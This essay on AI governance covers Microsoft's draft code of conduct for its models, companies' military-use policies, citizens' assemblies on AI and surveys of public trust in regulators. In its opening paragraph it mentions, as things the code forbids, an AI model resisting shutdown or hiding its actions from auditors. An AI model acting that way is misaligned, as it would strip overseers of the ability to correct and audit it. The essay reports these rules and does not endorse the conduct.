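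Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code has the most authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the model and then the user. A model must never resist shutdown or hide its actions from auditors, and it must fail at a task if succeeding would seriously violate the code.

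These rules guard mainly against an AI system acting on its own, and less against the people in charge of it. If a police force deploys the model, the force ranks second and the people it watches have no rank, so they depend on the code's own prohibitions for protection. The draft also doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

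### Whether a supplier to governments can keep its rules

Companies have a mixed record of limiting military uses of their AI. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its AI but kept two, and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

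So a company can keep to its text, at least for a few narrow rules and when it is willing to accept the losses. This is some evidence in companies' favour, since no security agency has given up a capability to keep a promise to a chatbot's users. But nothing obliges the next chief executive to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic's constitution doesn't name who may approve changes to it, though he thinks it is much too early to make it hard to amend. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-use models, so a specialised model for a government agency could follow other rules.

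An essay in Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write anything called a constitution. A political constitution binds the people who govern under it, but Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes, and the people affected have no vote. Publishing these documents still helps, because outsiders noticed the changes at Google and OpenAI by comparing the new text with the old.

### How an assembly works

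Organisers usually write to a large random sample of addresses. They then draw a smaller group from the people who reply, matching it to the population in age, sex, region and often education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that AI affects everyone but not everyone can take part in each decision, and that drawing lots lets people take turns. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, so it has a stake in their success too.

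Citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery, which makes it hard for a company or ministry to pick friendly ones. But few people accept the invitation, and those who do may be more interested in politics or have more free time than those who decline. Whoever picks the experts also has a great deal of influence over members who arrive knowing little about the subject.

Small assemblies can also leave out small groups by chance. If organisers drew 40 people at random, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population would have no member in the assembly 13 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 40), and a group that makes up 1 percent would have none 67 percent of the time. Organisers can reserve seats, but they have to know in advance whom a decision might harm, and the families in the Dutch benefits scandal would have been easy to miss.

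### What companies have asked the public

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals online. Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped in substance with the one Anthropic had written itself. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate.

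Little of the experiment reached Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution with help from Claude and some outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. The company learned a lot about its customers this way, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

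OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic inputs paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore advised the programme and thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. In August 2025 the company tried a more direct method called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people around the world judged how models should respond to difficult requests, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and the company changed the text on some of the points where they didn't.

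Meta's forums came closer to real deliberation. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants.

In each of these cases, the company paid for the exercise, chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. OpenAI asked people how a model should handle a request, but not whether the company should sell the model to the Pentagon. The exercises still have some value, since a company with no interest in the public's views would be very unlikely to publish where the public disagreed.

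### Assemblies that public bodies have held

The government of Snohomish County, Washington, asked residents how it should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends and more than 1,000 combined hours on the question, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. This example is unusually relevant to governments' conflicts of interest because the county was asking about its own conduct. However, the county had less at stake than a spy agency would, and such assemblies can normally only advise.

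EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a Swiss assembly that considered AI more broadly. Its 40 members, randomly chosen from residents of French-speaking Switzerland, made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL AI Center reports that recruitment started with 7,000 addresses from the national statistics office and included people from the age of 16, which is below the national voting age. The organiser calls itself a producer of independent knowledge and may well have been fair, but it belongs to one of the universities that built the Apertus model, so it had a stake by the standards applied to ministries and companies.

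In other countries, citizens' assemblies on AI are still only proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a report that calls for a permanent assembly in Britain. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make citizens' deliberation part of the UN's dialogue between governments.

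Citizens' assemblies on other subjects show that their effect depends heavily on how governments and parliaments respond. Ireland's assembly on abortion recommended changing the constitution, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, a convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened others. In 2021 the members met again and rated the government's use of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

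The German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further than either country in taking the agenda away from politicians. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, has chosen the subjects for assemblies, and the regional parliament must respond publicly to the assemblies' recommendations. But the region has about 80,000 people and no intelligence service, so its experience may not carry over to national governments with larger stakes in AI.

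### A global assembly

No national assembly can represent people in other countries. Landemore proposes a global consultation in stages, beginning with AI models that interview people through the companies' own platforms and produce a draft within months. Live online deliberation would then test the draft, followed by national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a final global assembly. The result would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

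She acknowledges the main weakness of the quickest stage: the companies' own models would summarise what humanity wants from the companies. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Using several competing models would leave a better record of disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

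Landemore and Tang (2026) give a separate argument for an assembly independent of both developers and states in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing AI development would hand the lead to the other. Landemore and Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, think both would prefer a shared slowdown if each trusted the other to keep to it. Evaluators who are brought in by the developers and apply the developers' own risk thresholds can't provide that trust. An assembly might be more credible, but it can't help if either government would rather have the lead than a shared slowdown.

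A global assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot in proportion to population would have about 175 members each from India and China and about 40 from the United States. That is fairer than one vote for each state. But members from China and other countries that jail critics might not dare to disagree with their governments, even if the draw was honest.

### Whom people say they trust

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various authorities to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, median trust was 55 percent for people's own country, 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Trust in people's own country ranged from 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia to 44 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Greece.

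Companies don't do better on public trust. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31 percent of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent two years earlier. The question differs from Pew's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys across many countries, people tended to trust their chatbot more than the company that made it, even though the company decides how the chatbot behaves.

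Pew's trust figures don't measure neutrality, because the survey asked about effectiveness, and a government can be effective at getting what it wants. Trust was about four times as high in India as in Greece, but that doesn't show that the Indian government is more impartial, and it has large industrial stakes in AI. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI. Both groups were judging the same government with the same stakes, so much of the gap must come from who was in office. Trust still matters, especially for close decisions, but high trust in an institution doesn't show that the trust is deserved.

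### When the state and the company want the same thing

Companies and governments can check each other only while they disagree. Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause came out because Anthropic refused it and went to court. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, far fewer documents would have become public.

When a company and a government are both content with an arrangement, customers may not be told about it, as happened with American telephone surveillance. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company was copying internet traffic for the NSA in a room in San Francisco. AT&T had legal and commercial reasons to cooperate and the government wanted the data, so neither had any reason to tell customers. Qwest, a smaller competitor, had reportedly refused to hand over call records, which shows that a company could say no. Customers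 sued, but in 2008 Congress granted immunity from such lawsuits to companies that had helped, and a federal judge dismissed dozens of cases the next year.

Companies and governments have closer ties in AI. Governments own shares in some of the firms they regulate, and in June 2025 the US Army made senior technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. These officers may give excellent advice, but an executive who advises the army on adopting AI, and whose company sells AI to the government, is poorly placed to warn the public about the army's use of AI or the company's sales to the government.

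An assembly would be most useful in such cases because its members have no contract to win or programme to defend. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could set limits on surveillance in advance without seeing secret files, but to review a secret programme it would need files held by the agency and its supplier.
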